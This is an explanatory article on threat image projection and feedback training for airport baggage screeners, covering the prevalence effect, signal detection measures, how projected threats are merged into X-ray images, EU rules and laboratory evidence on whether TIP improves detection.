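# Threat image projection and feedback training for airport baggage screeners

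## Why do baggage screeners miss threats, and how is a miss measured?

Airport baggage screeners inspect X-ray images of bags for guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items. Real weapons turn up very rarely, and a screener who lets one through usually never hears about it. Many airports use two tools to address this. Threat image projection (TIP) is software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a threat into the live stream, records the screener's response and gives feedback. Computer-based training (CBT) is practice away from the checkpoint on X-ray images with known contents, with feedback after each answer. Judging either tool requires some understanding of why screeners miss threats and what a detection score measures.

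### The task

A screener has only seconds for each image. *Aviation Security Screeners Visual Abilities & Visual Knowledge Measurement* (Schwaninger, Hardmeier and Hofer, 2005) puts the average inspection time at 3 to 5 seconds when passenger flow is high, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) gives a figure of around six seconds. The screener then either clears the bag for the passenger to take or rejects it, in which case a colleague searches it by hand or tests it for traces of explosive. Donnelly and colleagues point out that screeners reject bags not only when they see a weapon but also when so many objects overlap that they can't rule one out.

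X-ray images of bags take practice to read. The machine estimates what each region of the bag is made of and gives it a false colour: orange for light, organic material (most explosives, but also food and clothing), blue for metal, green for materials in between, and black where no X-rays get through. Nearly everything is partly transparent, so one patch of the image often shows several overlapping objects, and its colour reflects the average of their materials. An organic object lying across a metal one can therefore appear green, the colour that screeners have least reason to worry about.

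### Why threats get through

One reason screeners miss threats is that threats are rare. Prevalence is the share of inspected items that contain a target, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts it well below 1% at airport checkpoints. When targets become rare, people miss a larger share of the ones that do appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes the experiment that first demonstrated it, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. Professional training does not prevent the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found it in American airport screeners and in radiologists.

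Nothing alerts screeners to a miss, also, because the passenger takes the bag and leaves. After a false alarm, a colleague opens the bag and finds nothing, so the screener can learn of the mistake within minutes.

Laboratory evidence suggests that feedback would not cure the prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues pooled 29 publications and found that low prevalence pushed people further towards answering "no target" in experiments that gave feedback after every trial than in experiments that gave none. Their explanation is that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that an image was harmless, so people come to expect harmless images. The lack of feedback at the checkpoint therefore probably isn't what makes screeners reluctant to raise an alarm, but it does keep them from learning what the threats they missed looked like.

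Many threats look very different in an X-ray image from how they look in real life. Schwaninger and colleagues give the example of a gas spray, which most people would recognise in a photograph but novices struggle to recognise in an X-ray. A switchblade knife looks like something harmless, such as a pen. Improvised explosive devices (IEDs), or home-made bombs, are even harder to recognise because hardly anyone has seen one in any form and they have no standard shape. *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* (2026) explains that bomb-makers assemble them from readily available parts and may hide them inside laptops, phones or chargers.

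Schwaninger and colleagues gave two tests to 134 screeners and 134 novices to separate this kind of knowledge from general visual skill. The first showed a wide range of prohibited items in easy views for up to ten seconds each, so a miss mostly meant not knowing what the item looked like. The second used only guns and knives, which everybody knows, but rotated them, hid them under other objects and allowed four seconds. Screeners beat novices by about 16% in the first test and about 6% in the second, on a score that combines hits and false alarms. The comparison left out explosives, so it may well understate the gap in knowledge. It also can't show that training caused the gap, because the screeners had at least two years on the job and were on average almost twice as old as the novices.

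### What makes an image hard

Screeners who know what a gun looks like still miss guns, partly because of three features of the image: viewing angle, superposition and bag complexity. Viewing angle is the most obvious. A pistol lying flat is easy to recognize by its outline, but one pointing at the X-ray source appears as a compact lump. Superposition is the degree to which other objects lie over or under the threat. Bag complexity depends on how many other items there are, how jumbled they are (clutter) and how much of the bag is too dense for X-rays to penetrate (opacity).

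TIP can help to settle how much each of these matters on the job, because the software records every threat it inserts. In *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance*, Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues (2008) took a random sample of 16,329 TIP events from about 700 screeners at a large European airport. They scored each image on five factors, sorted the scores for each factor into five bins of equal width, and tested whether the hit rate, the share of threats that screeners caught, differed between bins. They then ran a controlled test in which 200 screeners from five European sites judged 1,024 bags, each once with a threat and once without. The table gives both sets of results. The effect size w measures how strongly hit rates differed across bins, and the last column gives the strength of the correlation with d', a measure of detection ability that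 the next part explains.

| Factor | How the researchers scored it | w, live TIP records | Correlation with d', controlled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| View difficulty | How badly screeners did on the same threat in the same view | .12 | .70 |
| Superposition | How little the threat alters the pixels of the bag image | .07 | .58 |
| Opacity | Share of the bag's area darker than a threshold | .03 | .22 |
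| Clutter | Amount of fine, irregular texture relative to bag size | .01 (not significant) | .05 (not significant) |
| Bag size | Number of pixels the bag covers | .02 (not significant) | .07 |

View difficulty ranks first and superposition second in both columns, which is reassuring because the two methods are so different. In the TIP data, however, the researchers defined view difficulty as the average miss rate for a given threat image in a given view and then used it to predict hits, so it was almost bound to predict them. It also absorbs everything else that makes one threat harder to detect than another, including whether it is a bomb or a knife, so the .12 isn't a clean measure of the effect of rotation. The superposition finding is more independent because superposition is calculated from the pixels alone. The effects in the live data are all modest, since a w of 0.1 is conventionally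 considered small. Nobody outside the project can convert them into percentage points because the hit rates are confidential.

The weak effect of clutter is also less certain than it looks in the table. When Schwaninger and colleagues reanalysed the controlled test with clutter and opacity merged into a single high-or-low rating of complexity, complexity had a large effect. In the 2005 test with guns and knives, it had the largest effect of the three factors on screeners. Clutter may matter little at the checkpoint, or the formula for clutter may not capture what people find cluttered, a possibility raised in the 2008 study.

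Eye-tracking gives some idea of why screeners miss threats in hard images. Donnelly and colleagues distinguish threats the screener never looks at from those the screener looks at but fails to recognise. In their experiments, more overlap between objects produced more errors of both kinds. When the objects were transparent, overlap also slowed people down considerably, because they had to work out which edges belonged to which object before they could decide.

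### Hits, false alarms and d'

Every decision about a bag has one of four outcomes.

| | Screener flags the bag | Screener clears the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Bag contains a threat | Hit | Miss |
| Bag is harmless | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of images containing a threat that the screener flags. The miss rate is 100% minus H. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless images that the screener flags. A high hit rate alone is weak evidence of skill, since a screener who flagged every bag would score 100%.

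Signal detection theory offers a way to combine the two rates. It assumes that each image leaves the screener with a certain amount of evidence for a threat. Harmless images produce a bell-shaped spread of evidence, and images with threats produce a second spread, higher on average but overlapping with the first. The screener flags a bag when the evidence passes a cut-off point, the response criterion. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two spreads, and it describes how well the person tells threats from harmless items, whatever their readiness to raise an alarm. The formulas are:

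d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a proportion p of the standard normal distribution lies. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. The criterion c is positive when a person needs a lot of evidence before raising an alarm, and negative when they need only a little.

A screener with 80% hits and 10% false alarms has a d' of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12, and a c of about +0.22. If a stern talk from a supervisor moves the same screener to 90% hits and 20% false alarms, d' is 1.28 + 0.84, still about 2.12, but c falls to about −0.22. The miss rate has halved, but the screener is no better at telling threats from harmless items. The extra hits come from flagging more of everything, so colleagues now have to search 200 of every 1,000 harmless bags instead of 100.

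Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 professional screeners to judge some blocks of images as they would at the checkpoint and, in other blocks, to clear a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. The researchers excluded the results of ten screeners who barely changed their behaviour. Among the rest, the second instruction raised the hit rate for threats familiar from training from 79% to 90%, and the false alarm rate from 9% to 25%. The median time to correctly clear a harmless bag rose from 5.9 to 9.5 seconds. Screeners looked at the threats about as often under both instructions, so the second instruction seems to have changed how they judged what they saw rather than how well they searched.

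There is a catch, though. In that experiment d' did not stay put; it fell from 2.25 to 2.01, as if being more careful had made the screeners worse at their job. Sterchi and colleagues put this down to the formula. The standard d' assumes that the two spreads of evidence are equally wide, whereas threats range from the glaringly obvious to the nearly invisible, which probably makes their spread wider. An alternative measure, d<sub>a</sub>, allows for this with a parameter s, the width of the harmless spread divided by the width of the threat spread:

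d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

When s is 1, this equals d'. In a second experiment with 124 screeners, s was about 0.54, and with s set to 0.6 the scores in the first experiment barely changed (2.03 and 2.08). The choice of s also changes the result of the worked example. With s at 0.6, the screener's two performances score about 1.95 and 2.17, so the second is somewhat better. Sterchi and colleagues recommend looking first at the raw hit and false alarm rates. If hits rise while false alarms fall, detection has improved and no formula is needed. If both move in the same direction, the answer depends on the model, and they advise calculating the result with s at 0.5 as well as at 1.

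This advice is hard to follow with live TIP data. TIP software usually projects a stored threat, called a fictional threat item (FTI), into the image of a real passenger's bag and logs a hit or a miss. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, had nearly 1.2 million such events from one airport but could not calculate a false alarm rate. The system only kept totals of the other bags that screeners rejected, and many of those rejections were for oversized liquids or for electronics that passengers had failed to take out. A rising TIP score could therefore mean that screeners are better at detecting threats, or only that they are more willing to report one.

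The distinction also helps to sort the causes of misses. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, rarity made people demand much more evidence before reporting a target but had no consistent effect on sensitivity. Screeners can also miss a bomb because they don't know what it looks like in an X-ray image, and lowering their criterion would then mostly add false alarms. TIP is meant to address the rarity of threats and the lack of feedback after a miss, by showing screeners threats more often and telling them at once how they did. CBT is meant to improve what screeners know and can recognise, including familiar threats in difficult views.

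## How does threat image projection work?

### One TIP event

TIP software picks passenger bags at random, at a rate set by a supervisor, such as 3 in every 100. For each bag it picks, the software takes an FTI from its library, merges it into the bag's X-ray image and shows the result on the screen.

The European Commission's detailed rules on aviation security, Regulation 2015/1998, forbid any sign that a projection is coming or has just happened until the system tells the screener the result. The screener works as usual, pressing a button if something looks like a prohibited item and otherwise clearing the bag. The next step depends on whether the image contained a fictional threat item (FTI).

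| | FTI in the image | No FTI in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Screener presses the button | The system confirms the FTI and records a hit. The screener inspects the bag again without it. | The system reports that there was no FTI. A colleague searches the bag or tests it for traces of explosive. |
| Screener clears the bag | The system shows the FTI and records a miss. | No message appears and the passenger takes the bag. |

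The Commission also requires a message when the screener can see that a projection has failed. Messages must not cover the bag image, and they stay on screen until the screener clears them. After a hit or a miss, the FTI must stay visible alongside the message. A screener who has just missed a projected bomb therefore sees what it looked like, which never happens after a real miss.

The second inspection is necessary because the bag belongs to a real passenger and could contain a real knife as well as the fictional gun. The FTI may also have covered the knife. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners therefore had to analyse the image again once the FTI was gone.

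Screeners can easily misread the message that appears when they press the button and the image contains no FTI. If something looked like a bomb and the software didn't put it there, it could be a real bomb, so the message should make the screener more suspicious. Buser and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that screeners who only ever see threats through TIP may instead take "no FTI" to mean that the bag is safe. They give this as one reason for airports to keep running covert tests, in which an instructed person tries to carry a prohibited item through the checkpoint.

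Screeners log in with their own user ID, so the system can record each person's hits and misses. The Commission requires the system to be able to store these results for at least 12 months. Rapiscan Systems, which makes X-ray machines, lets supervisors compare screeners by the number of bags, hits, misses and "non-TIP events". Supervisors can also change an "initial decision time" and a "secondary decision time", which presumably set how long a screener has for the first and second looks.

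### How the software merges two X-ray images

X-rays pass through both a gun and the bag it is in, so the merged image has to show both. Pasting a picture of the gun over a picture of the bag would hide whatever lay behind the gun.

At each point of the image, the machine measures what share of the beam gets through. Suppose one object lets through 50% of the beam and a second object, lying behind it, lets through 40% of whatever reaches it. The second object receives only half of the original beam and passes on 40% of that half, which leaves 20%. To merge an FTI with a bag, the software does the same multiplication for every pixel:

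T(merged) = T(bag) × T(threat)

T stands for transmission, the share of the beam that gets through. The rule follows from the Beer-Lambert law, under which a material of thickness x with an absorption coefficient μ transmits a share e^(−μx) of the beam. For two materials in a row:

e^(−μ₁x₁) × e^(−μ₂x₂) = e^(−(μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂))

The transmissions of the bag and the threat multiply because their absorptions add up. If part of a bag transmits 20% of the X-rays and the threat transmits 40%, the combined transmission is 8%. Averaging the two images would instead give 30%, so adding a gun would make that part of the bag look emptier.

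Rogers, Jaccard and colleagues (2016), in *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security*, point out that multiplication is a simplification. It treats every pixel separately, but in a real scan some X-rays bounce off one object and land in another part of the image. Scanners also colour images by material, which they identify by comparing images taken at two X-ray energies. Materials absorb different shares of the beam at each energy, so the software needs to multiply the transmissions at each energy before it works out the colour, or the merged image will have the wrong colours.

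The multiplication also helps to explain why the same FTI can be easy to spot in one bag and almost invisible in another. A threat that transmits 50% darkens a shirt that transmits 80% to 40%, which is hard to overlook. Over a dense piece of equipment, the same threat reduces transmission from 4% to 2%, and both values look practically black. This is the superposition effect that Schwaninger and colleagues found in live TIP data. Since the software chooses the bag and the position within it at random, some screeners will get easier images than others by chance.

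TIP first requires an image of the threat alone. In work reviewed by Rogers and colleagues, researchers cut objects out of cargo scans by reversing the multiplication, dividing each pixel by an estimate of the background. If a gun and the container wall together transmit 36% of the X-rays, and the wall alone transmits 90%, the gun must transmit 40%. Another group calculated what a threat would look like from a three-dimensional computer model, then added the blur and noise of a real scanner. Rogers and colleagues think this could be particularly useful for adding new threats, such as 3D-printed weapons, to TIP libraries.

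Random placement works reasonably well in a flat X-ray image because real objects overlap there too. But a bomb may appear to pass through a shoe, and a screener who spots such an artifact can identify the FTI without recognising the bomb.

### Why CT scanners need an empty space

Airports increasingly use computed tomography (CT) scanners, which produce a three-dimensional image of the bag. A gun and a book can overlap in a flat image because one lies on top of the other, but in a three-dimensional image the screener can see that a gun occupying the same space as a solid book is physically impossible. The software therefore has to find somewhere the threat could fit, ideally a void (an empty space) inside the bag.

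Wang, Megherbi and Breckon (2020), in *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, describe a way to do this automatically. They scan each threat on its own, supported only by light material such as foam, and remove the background. They then divide the image of the bag into voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, and give each voxel a penalty. The penalty is zero for an empty voxel inside the bag, increases with density for an occupied one, and is very high for any voxel outside the bag.

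The next task is to find the cheapest place for the threat. The software can move the threat in three directions and turn it about three axes, so it has six numbers to choose. It looks for the combination that minimises

overlap cost + λ₁ × (severe overlap) + λ₂ × (height in the bag)

The overlap cost is the total cost of the voxels the threat would occupy. The second term adds a penalty for voxels whose cost exceeds a set limit. The third lowers the cost of positions near the bottom, because a gun in a half-empty suitcase should lie at the bottom rather than float in the middle. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much the second and third terms count. There are too many combinations to try them all, so Wang and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation, which starts from many candidate solutions and repeatedly moves each one towards the best found so far.

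Most suitcases are too full to have an empty space the size of a gun. For these, the method lets the threat overlap with low-density material, usually clothing. This compromise is still believable, since someone hiding a gun might well wrap it in clothes.

In the last step, the software adds the streaks that metal causes in a CT image. These streaks run through the objects around the metal, and a metal gun without them would look out of place. Earlier attempts at projection in CT images had failed because visible flaws let operators recognise the inserted threats. Based on qualitative evaluations, Wang and colleagues describe their results as indistinguishable from real scans.

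### Inserted threats or whole stored bags

A system can also show a combined threat image (CTI), a stored image of an entire bag with a threat already in it, instead of inserting an FTI into the image of a real bag. The CTI appears between the images of two real bags. Someone can check every CTI in advance and discard any that look unrealistic or are far too easy or too hard. Buser and colleagues expect this to make the scores more accurate, but their data came only from FTIs.

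The European Commission allows CTIs only where screeners cannot see the bags entering the machine, because a screener who saw a rucksack go in and a suitcase appear on the screen would know it was a test. This rules out CTIs at checkpoints like the one that Buser and colleagues studied, where the screener sat right beside the machine. CTIs are better suited to hold (checked) baggage. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues discuss used CTIs for hold baggage and FTIs for cabin baggage.

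Screeners can also remember a whole bag. The Commission requires a library large enough to reasonably ensure that no screener sees the same CTI twice within 12 months. Screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues averaged 345 TIP events per half-year. At that pace, a CTI system would need around 700 different bags per screener per year to avoid repeats.

The biggest advantage of whole stored images is that the library can also include bags already checked and found harmless. If a screener flags one of these, the system can record a false alarm. The airport then has both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, which it needs to calculate d' and the response criterion.

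An FTI system has no such images, and when a screener flags a real bag, the software can't distinguish a false alarm from a justified rejection. An airport could in principle calculate the false alarm rate by recording the result of every search and linking it to the screener's decision. Buser and colleagues had no such records, and they cite several earlier studies that also lacked false alarm data.

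However, each stored harmless image takes extra time to inspect, and measuring a false alarm rate with any precision requires many of them. An FTI adds only a second look at a bag that the screener had to inspect anyway.

### How many threats, and which ones

FTI systems typically project a threat into 1% to 4% of bags. The target at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied was 2.9%. At that rate, a screener who sees the average of 345 fictional threats per half-year screens about 12,000 bags. For the same number of bags, the screener would see about 120 fictional threats at a rate of 1% and about 480 at 4%. The rate therefore affects how quickly an airport can collect enough responses to judge a screener's performance.

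Nearly every weapon that screeners see on the screen is fictional. *Review of the Literature Related to Screening Airline Passenger Baggage* (Lofaro, Gibb and colleagues, 1994), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports that screeners at American checkpoints processed over 535 million people in the second half of 1989 and found 1,464 firearms, or about one for every 365,000 people. An average screener in the TIP study would have needed well over a decade to inspect 365,000 bags.

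The airport had single-view X-ray machines, which show the bag from one angle, and dual-view machines, which show it from two. Each type had its own library. The table shows how many FTIs each library contained, with a range where the number changed during the four years of the study.

| Library | IEDs | Guns | Knives | Other items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-view | 600 | 100–148 | 124–252 | 48–144 | 1,000 |
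| Dual-view | 644–652 | 148–152 | 146–152 | 52 | 1,000–1,008 |

At least 60% of the FTIs were home-made bombs, though passengers almost never carry them. Apart from the firearms, American screeners found ten explosive or incendiary devices in six months of 1989: five grenades, three fireworks, a flare gun and a tear gas device. Giving bombs most of the space in the libraries still makes sense, because a bomb can destroy an aircraft and screeners have hardly any other chance to learn what one looks like on the screen.

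Each threat item appeared in four FTIs that showed it from different angles, so a library of 1,000 FTIs contained only about 250 different objects. Wang and colleagues give the same figures as the minimum for a TIP library, with at least 100 new images a year. The airport told Buser and colleagues that it replaced at least 10% of its images annually, or at least 100 in a library of 1,000.

Each library supplied about half of the TIP events, so an average screener saw around 345 FTIs a year from each. If the software chose evenly, a particular FTI came up about once in three years, and a particular object, from any angle, about 1.4 times a year. That is little repetition, although screeners who worked more hours would have seen more. Airports can also change the mix. Rapiscan Systems lets supervisors set the percentage of projections for each category, so they could show more knives if their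 screeners kept missing them.

### From radar operators to airports

The idea is older than airport screening. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent noted that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar operators and factory inspectors more effective. American airports began to screen passengers and their cabin bags in 1973, and for the first two decades the FAA tested screeners by other means.

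An FAA inspector would pose as a passenger and carry a test object through the checkpoint. According to Lofaro and colleagues, a typical object was fake dynamite wired to a large clock, in a briefcase, with little attempt to hide it. Many screeners also knew the inspectors by sight. Even so, screeners found the object only about 80% of the time in 2,419 tests at 28 major airports in late 1986, and the rate at the worst site was 34%. The FAA later reported a rate slightly above 90%, but the value of that improvement is unclear. One investigator quoted in the review thought most screeners would probably not recognise a real bomb, because their training had concentrated on the test objects.

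Lofaro and colleagues wanted to develop a test for choosing good applicants. To find out whether the test worked, they needed a trustworthy measure of how well people did the job afterwards, and they chose what they called "false image projection" during normal operations. The hope that projection might also improve detection was separate from this use.

The FAA combined the two purposes in its Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS), after the Gore Commission, a US government inquiry into aviation safety and security, recommended better training for screeners in 1996. Flight International reported that the FAA had awarded an $11 million contract for CBT workstations, extending the system from 19 test airports to 79. The workstations would be used to test applicants, train new screeners and run refresher courses. A TIP module, still in development, would project images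 of IEDs onto real bags and scale them automatically to fit. The FAA expected it to simulate thousands of threats.

These were the FAA's plans in the 1990s. They do not show what American rules are now, because the Transportation Security Administration has since taken over screening.

TIP has long been a regulated part of cabin baggage screening in Britain. The defence contractor QinetiQ says in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that it has supported the scheme for over 20 years. The EU issued its first detailed aviation security rules in 2003. In a later act, the European Commission stated that TIP also needed performance requirements, and that the Commission should consider reviewing them at least every two years, particularly as larger image libraries became available.

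### What European rules require

Besides covering messages and the storage of results, Regulation 2015/1998, as the European Commission adopted it in 2015, requires that airports be able to set the percentage of projections. Threats must appear throughout the bag rather than in one fixed place, and TIP must not interfere with the normal working of the X-ray machine. Only authorised people may change the settings, and each system needs an administrator responsible for them. National authorities must check regularly that projections are realistic and relevant and that the libraries are up to date. A separate Commission decision, C(2015) 8005, contains further technical requirements.

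The European Commission has since amended the regulation. A 2025 amendment tightened the training, certification and recertification of security staff, with theoretical and practical tests, according to *EU adopts new aviation security Regulation*, a notice by the European Regions Airline Association. Some of these changes took effect on 1 January 2026. The aims stated in the recitals of a further amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), concern matters such as access control, airport supplies and explosive detection dogs, but not TIP.

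National authorities also approve the software. The French civil aviation technical service, STAC (2026), issues TIP certificates for specific X-ray machine models, with separate certificates for cabin and hold baggage. The UK keeps its own list of approved libraries, *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2025). In April 2026 it expanded the list to cover hold baggage libraries, including one from Rapiscan with provisional approval.

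Buser and colleagues report that the EU requires additional training for screeners whose TIP performance falls below a certain threshold. The points on TIP in the 2015 regulation don't specify the threshold. Often, these screeners must also pass recertification before they can return to screening bags. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

The score is normally just the hit rate, the share of projected threats that the screener detects, so a screener worried about falling below the threshold can raise their score by pressing the button at the slightest doubt.

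## Does inserting fictional threats make screeners find more real ones?

Aviation authorities tend to assume that TIP makes screeners better at finding real threats. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tells passengers on a web page called *Threat Image Projection* that the projected threats keep its officers "focused and attentive". QinetiQ, which manages the British stock of threat items, lists familiarity with threats, motivation and vigilance among TIP's benefits.

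In *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, a document for the FAA, Cormier and Fobes (1996) explain why TIP should help screeners find more real threats. They reason that a screener who rarely sees a threat gradually forgets how to work through a difficult image. The screener also becomes reluctant to raise alarms, because nearly all of them turn out to be false and false alarms tend to have unpleasant consequences. TIP makes threats less rare, and its feedback informs and motivates the screener.

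Laboratory experiments support the early steps of this argument quite well. There is less evidence for the later steps and almost none for the conclusion.

### How many more threats do people miss when threats are rare?

In the 2005 experiment that first demonstrated the prevalence effect, people looked for tools among other everyday objects, and misses rose from 7% to 30%. Jeremy Wolfe, the psychologist who led that study, and his colleagues repeated it in 2007 with X-ray images of baggage. Volunteers missed 20% of the threats when half the bags contained one, and 46% when only 2% did. False alarms also fell, and sensitivity did not change significantly, so the volunteers had mainly become less willing to report a threat.

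People also give up sooner when targets are rare. Deciding that nothing is there normally takes longer than finding something, because you have to search the whole image. But at 1% prevalence in the 2005 experiment, "nothing there" answers were faster. Donnelly and colleagues describe eye-tracking research in which searchers looked at fewer objects per image as targets became rarer.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* proposes a more benign explanation. Someone who has pressed the "no target" key fifty times in a row may press it again a moment before noticing the target. To test this, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for tools among other objects and gave half of them an extra key for reversing their previous answer. The table shows the miss rates.

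| Prevalence | Group without the correction key | Group with the key, before corrections | Group with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When corrections were counted, the rarity of targets no longer had a significant effect. People used the correction key almost entirely to fix misses. Those without the key slowed by about 0.16 seconds after missing a rare target, even though nobody had told them about the miss, which suggests that they often knew they had missed something.

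If hasty key presses explained misses at airports, a button for calling back the last bag would do more good than TIP. But Fleck and Mitroff's result has not held up well. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, report that other researchers, themselves included, failed to replicate it, and that one of the two original authors later published a prevalence effect of his own. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, sensibly reconcile the findings by proposing that hasty key presses account for the extra misses in easy searches with few objects, but that in harder searches people keep missing rare targets even when they have to confirm every answer. Searching bags is hard, and Fleck and Mitroff themselves called a direct link between their task and baggage screening tenuous.

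Individual results vary widely around these averages. In one experiment that Peltier and Becker discuss, three of 40 people found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In their own study of 141 students, those who did well when half the images contained a target also tended to do well when only 10% contained one (a correlation of 0.67).

### Does adding more targets help?

In 2007, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets. According to Peltier and Becker, these included making people answer more slowly, having two people search together and adding other, more common targets. Detection improved only when the group interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback.

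In an experiment described by Chen and Howe, volunteers practised on 300 images and then judged 1,000 baggage images without feedback, 2% of which contained threats. Ten bursts of 40 images were scattered among these, with threats in half the images and feedback on the volunteers' answers. The miss rate for the rare threats fell to about the level in the bursts, but false alarms rose. Sensitivity (d') stayed roughly the same, so the volunteers had become more willing to report a threat but no better at recognising one.

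False feedback produces a similar shift. Peltier and Becker cite an experiment in which researchers told people that they had missed a target on 20% of the trials where they had correctly answered "no target". This made targets seem more common, and both hits and false alarms increased.

Which targets people see more often also seems to matter. On Chen and Howe's reading of the 2007 experiments, common decoys helped when they belonged to the same category as the rare target. People looking for "any tool" found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. But showing a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1% of them. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, likewise reports that people looking for both a common target and a rare one tend to miss the rare one.

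This could be a problem for TIP, because at least 60% of the images in the libraries that Buser and colleagues described were home-made bombs. Such a library might make screeners expect bombs without making them expect knives. That depends on whether screeners think of prohibited items as one category, like tools, or as several, and the laboratory results don't show which.

### The 2013 study of American screeners

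Most of these experiments used students. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 newly trained American officers as part of their final evaluation after training. The officers looked for threats in simulated bags, in five blocks:

| Block | Prevalence | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 5% or less | None |
| 4 | 50% | Full |
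| 5 | As low as in the first three | None |

The officers missed a larger share of threats in the first three blocks than in the fourth. Some of the improvement carried over to the fifth block. Threats were as rare there as in the first three, but the officers did better and were readier to report a threat. Chen and Howe add that d' also rose, as it did in a similar study of specialists who check cell samples for cervical cancer. These two results are more encouraging than the one from 2007 because they suggest that a burst can improve people's skill somewhat, as well as making them readier to raise an alarm.

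The cause of the gain is unclear. The fourth block was the only one with common threats and the only one with feedback, so either or both could have produced it. Practice could also have contributed, since the fifth block came last. The first three blocks are a partial check on practice, but the officers got no feedback in them and so had little to learn from.

TIP provides both extra threats and feedback, and the number of fictional threats it needs depends on which of the two helps more. If most of the benefit comes from feedback, a few a day could be enough, provided that screeners study what they missed. If most of it comes from seeing threats more often, TIP would need far more than any airport projects. Researchers could test this by giving some screeners a burst of frequent threats without feedback and others feedback while threats remain rare.

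The officers also knew they were being evaluated, and the fifth block came immediately after the burst. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the gain would last through months of ordinary shifts.

### Catch trials in breast screening

Chen and Howe tested something closer to TIP, hoping to propose it for clinical use. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, and a third decides when they disagree. Chen and Howe wondered whether it would be better to have one person read each image and use the time saved for catch trials, which are extra images that always contain a target.

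The volunteers were young adults with no medical training. In the first experiment, they searched noisy backgrounds for a faint letter T, which appeared in 4% of the test images. The catch trials raised the overall prevalence to 44%, which required about 70 extra images for every 100 test images. The volunteers knew about the catch trials and received feedback only on those. Separate reviewers checked the test images that the volunteers had marked.

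The volunteers became more careful with catch trials, taking an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. The hit rate was probably higher with catch trials (odds of about 9 to 1, from resampling the data), but so was the false alarm rate (about 6 to 1). The odds that sensitivity (d') had improved were only about 3 to 1. A second experiment replaced the letters with fuzzy blobs resembling tumours. Hits and false alarms both rose again and sensitivity was about the same, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

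This is weaker evidence against TIP than it looks. The experiments compared catch trials with two readers plus a third who settled disagreements, whereas the alternative to TIP at a checkpoint is usually one screener without it. Catch trials could improve a lone searcher considerably and still only match three people. The experiments were also small, with seven pairs of initial observers in each. They do add another case in which inserting many targets mostly changed people's willingness to say "yes". That change may still be worthwhile for an airport, since missing a bomb is far worse than searching a bag unnecessarily, but the extra hits would come with longer queues.

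### Is one threat in every 34 bags enough?

At the 2.9% rate that Buser and colleagues reported, a screener sees a fictional threat about once in 34 bags. Laboratory searchers still miss many targets at similar frequencies. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, report that searchers miss 30–40% of targets when prevalence is 1–2%. TIP therefore raises the frequency of threats into the range that psychologists use to show that people miss rare targets.

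TIP also shows targets at a much lower rate than the experiments that worked. The 2007 bursts contained 200 targets for every 1,000 ordinary images. TIP at 2.9% adds 29 threats to 1,000 bags, about a seventh as many, and spreads them out. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, which is about the average gap between two fictional threats. Because the software picks bags at random, some gaps are far longer, and about 1 in 20 stretches of 100 bags would contain no fictional threat.

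However, most of the experiments compare 2% with 50%, and no checkpoint has ever had a prevalence of 50%. The relevant comparison is between 3% and almost zero. Signal detection theory gives some idea of how different those two are. For someone trying to keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, the ideal response criterion is to raise an alarm when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a threat as from a harmless bag, where

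β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and p is the prevalence. Suppose for simplicity that the two costs are equal. Then β is 1 at a prevalence of 50% and about 33 at 2.9%. At one in 365,000, the rate at which American checkpoints found firearms among passengers in 1989, it is about 365,000. Making misses more expensive would lower all three values by the same factor. By this measure TIP takes a screener most of the way from "almost never" to "half the time", even though 2.9% still sounds rare.

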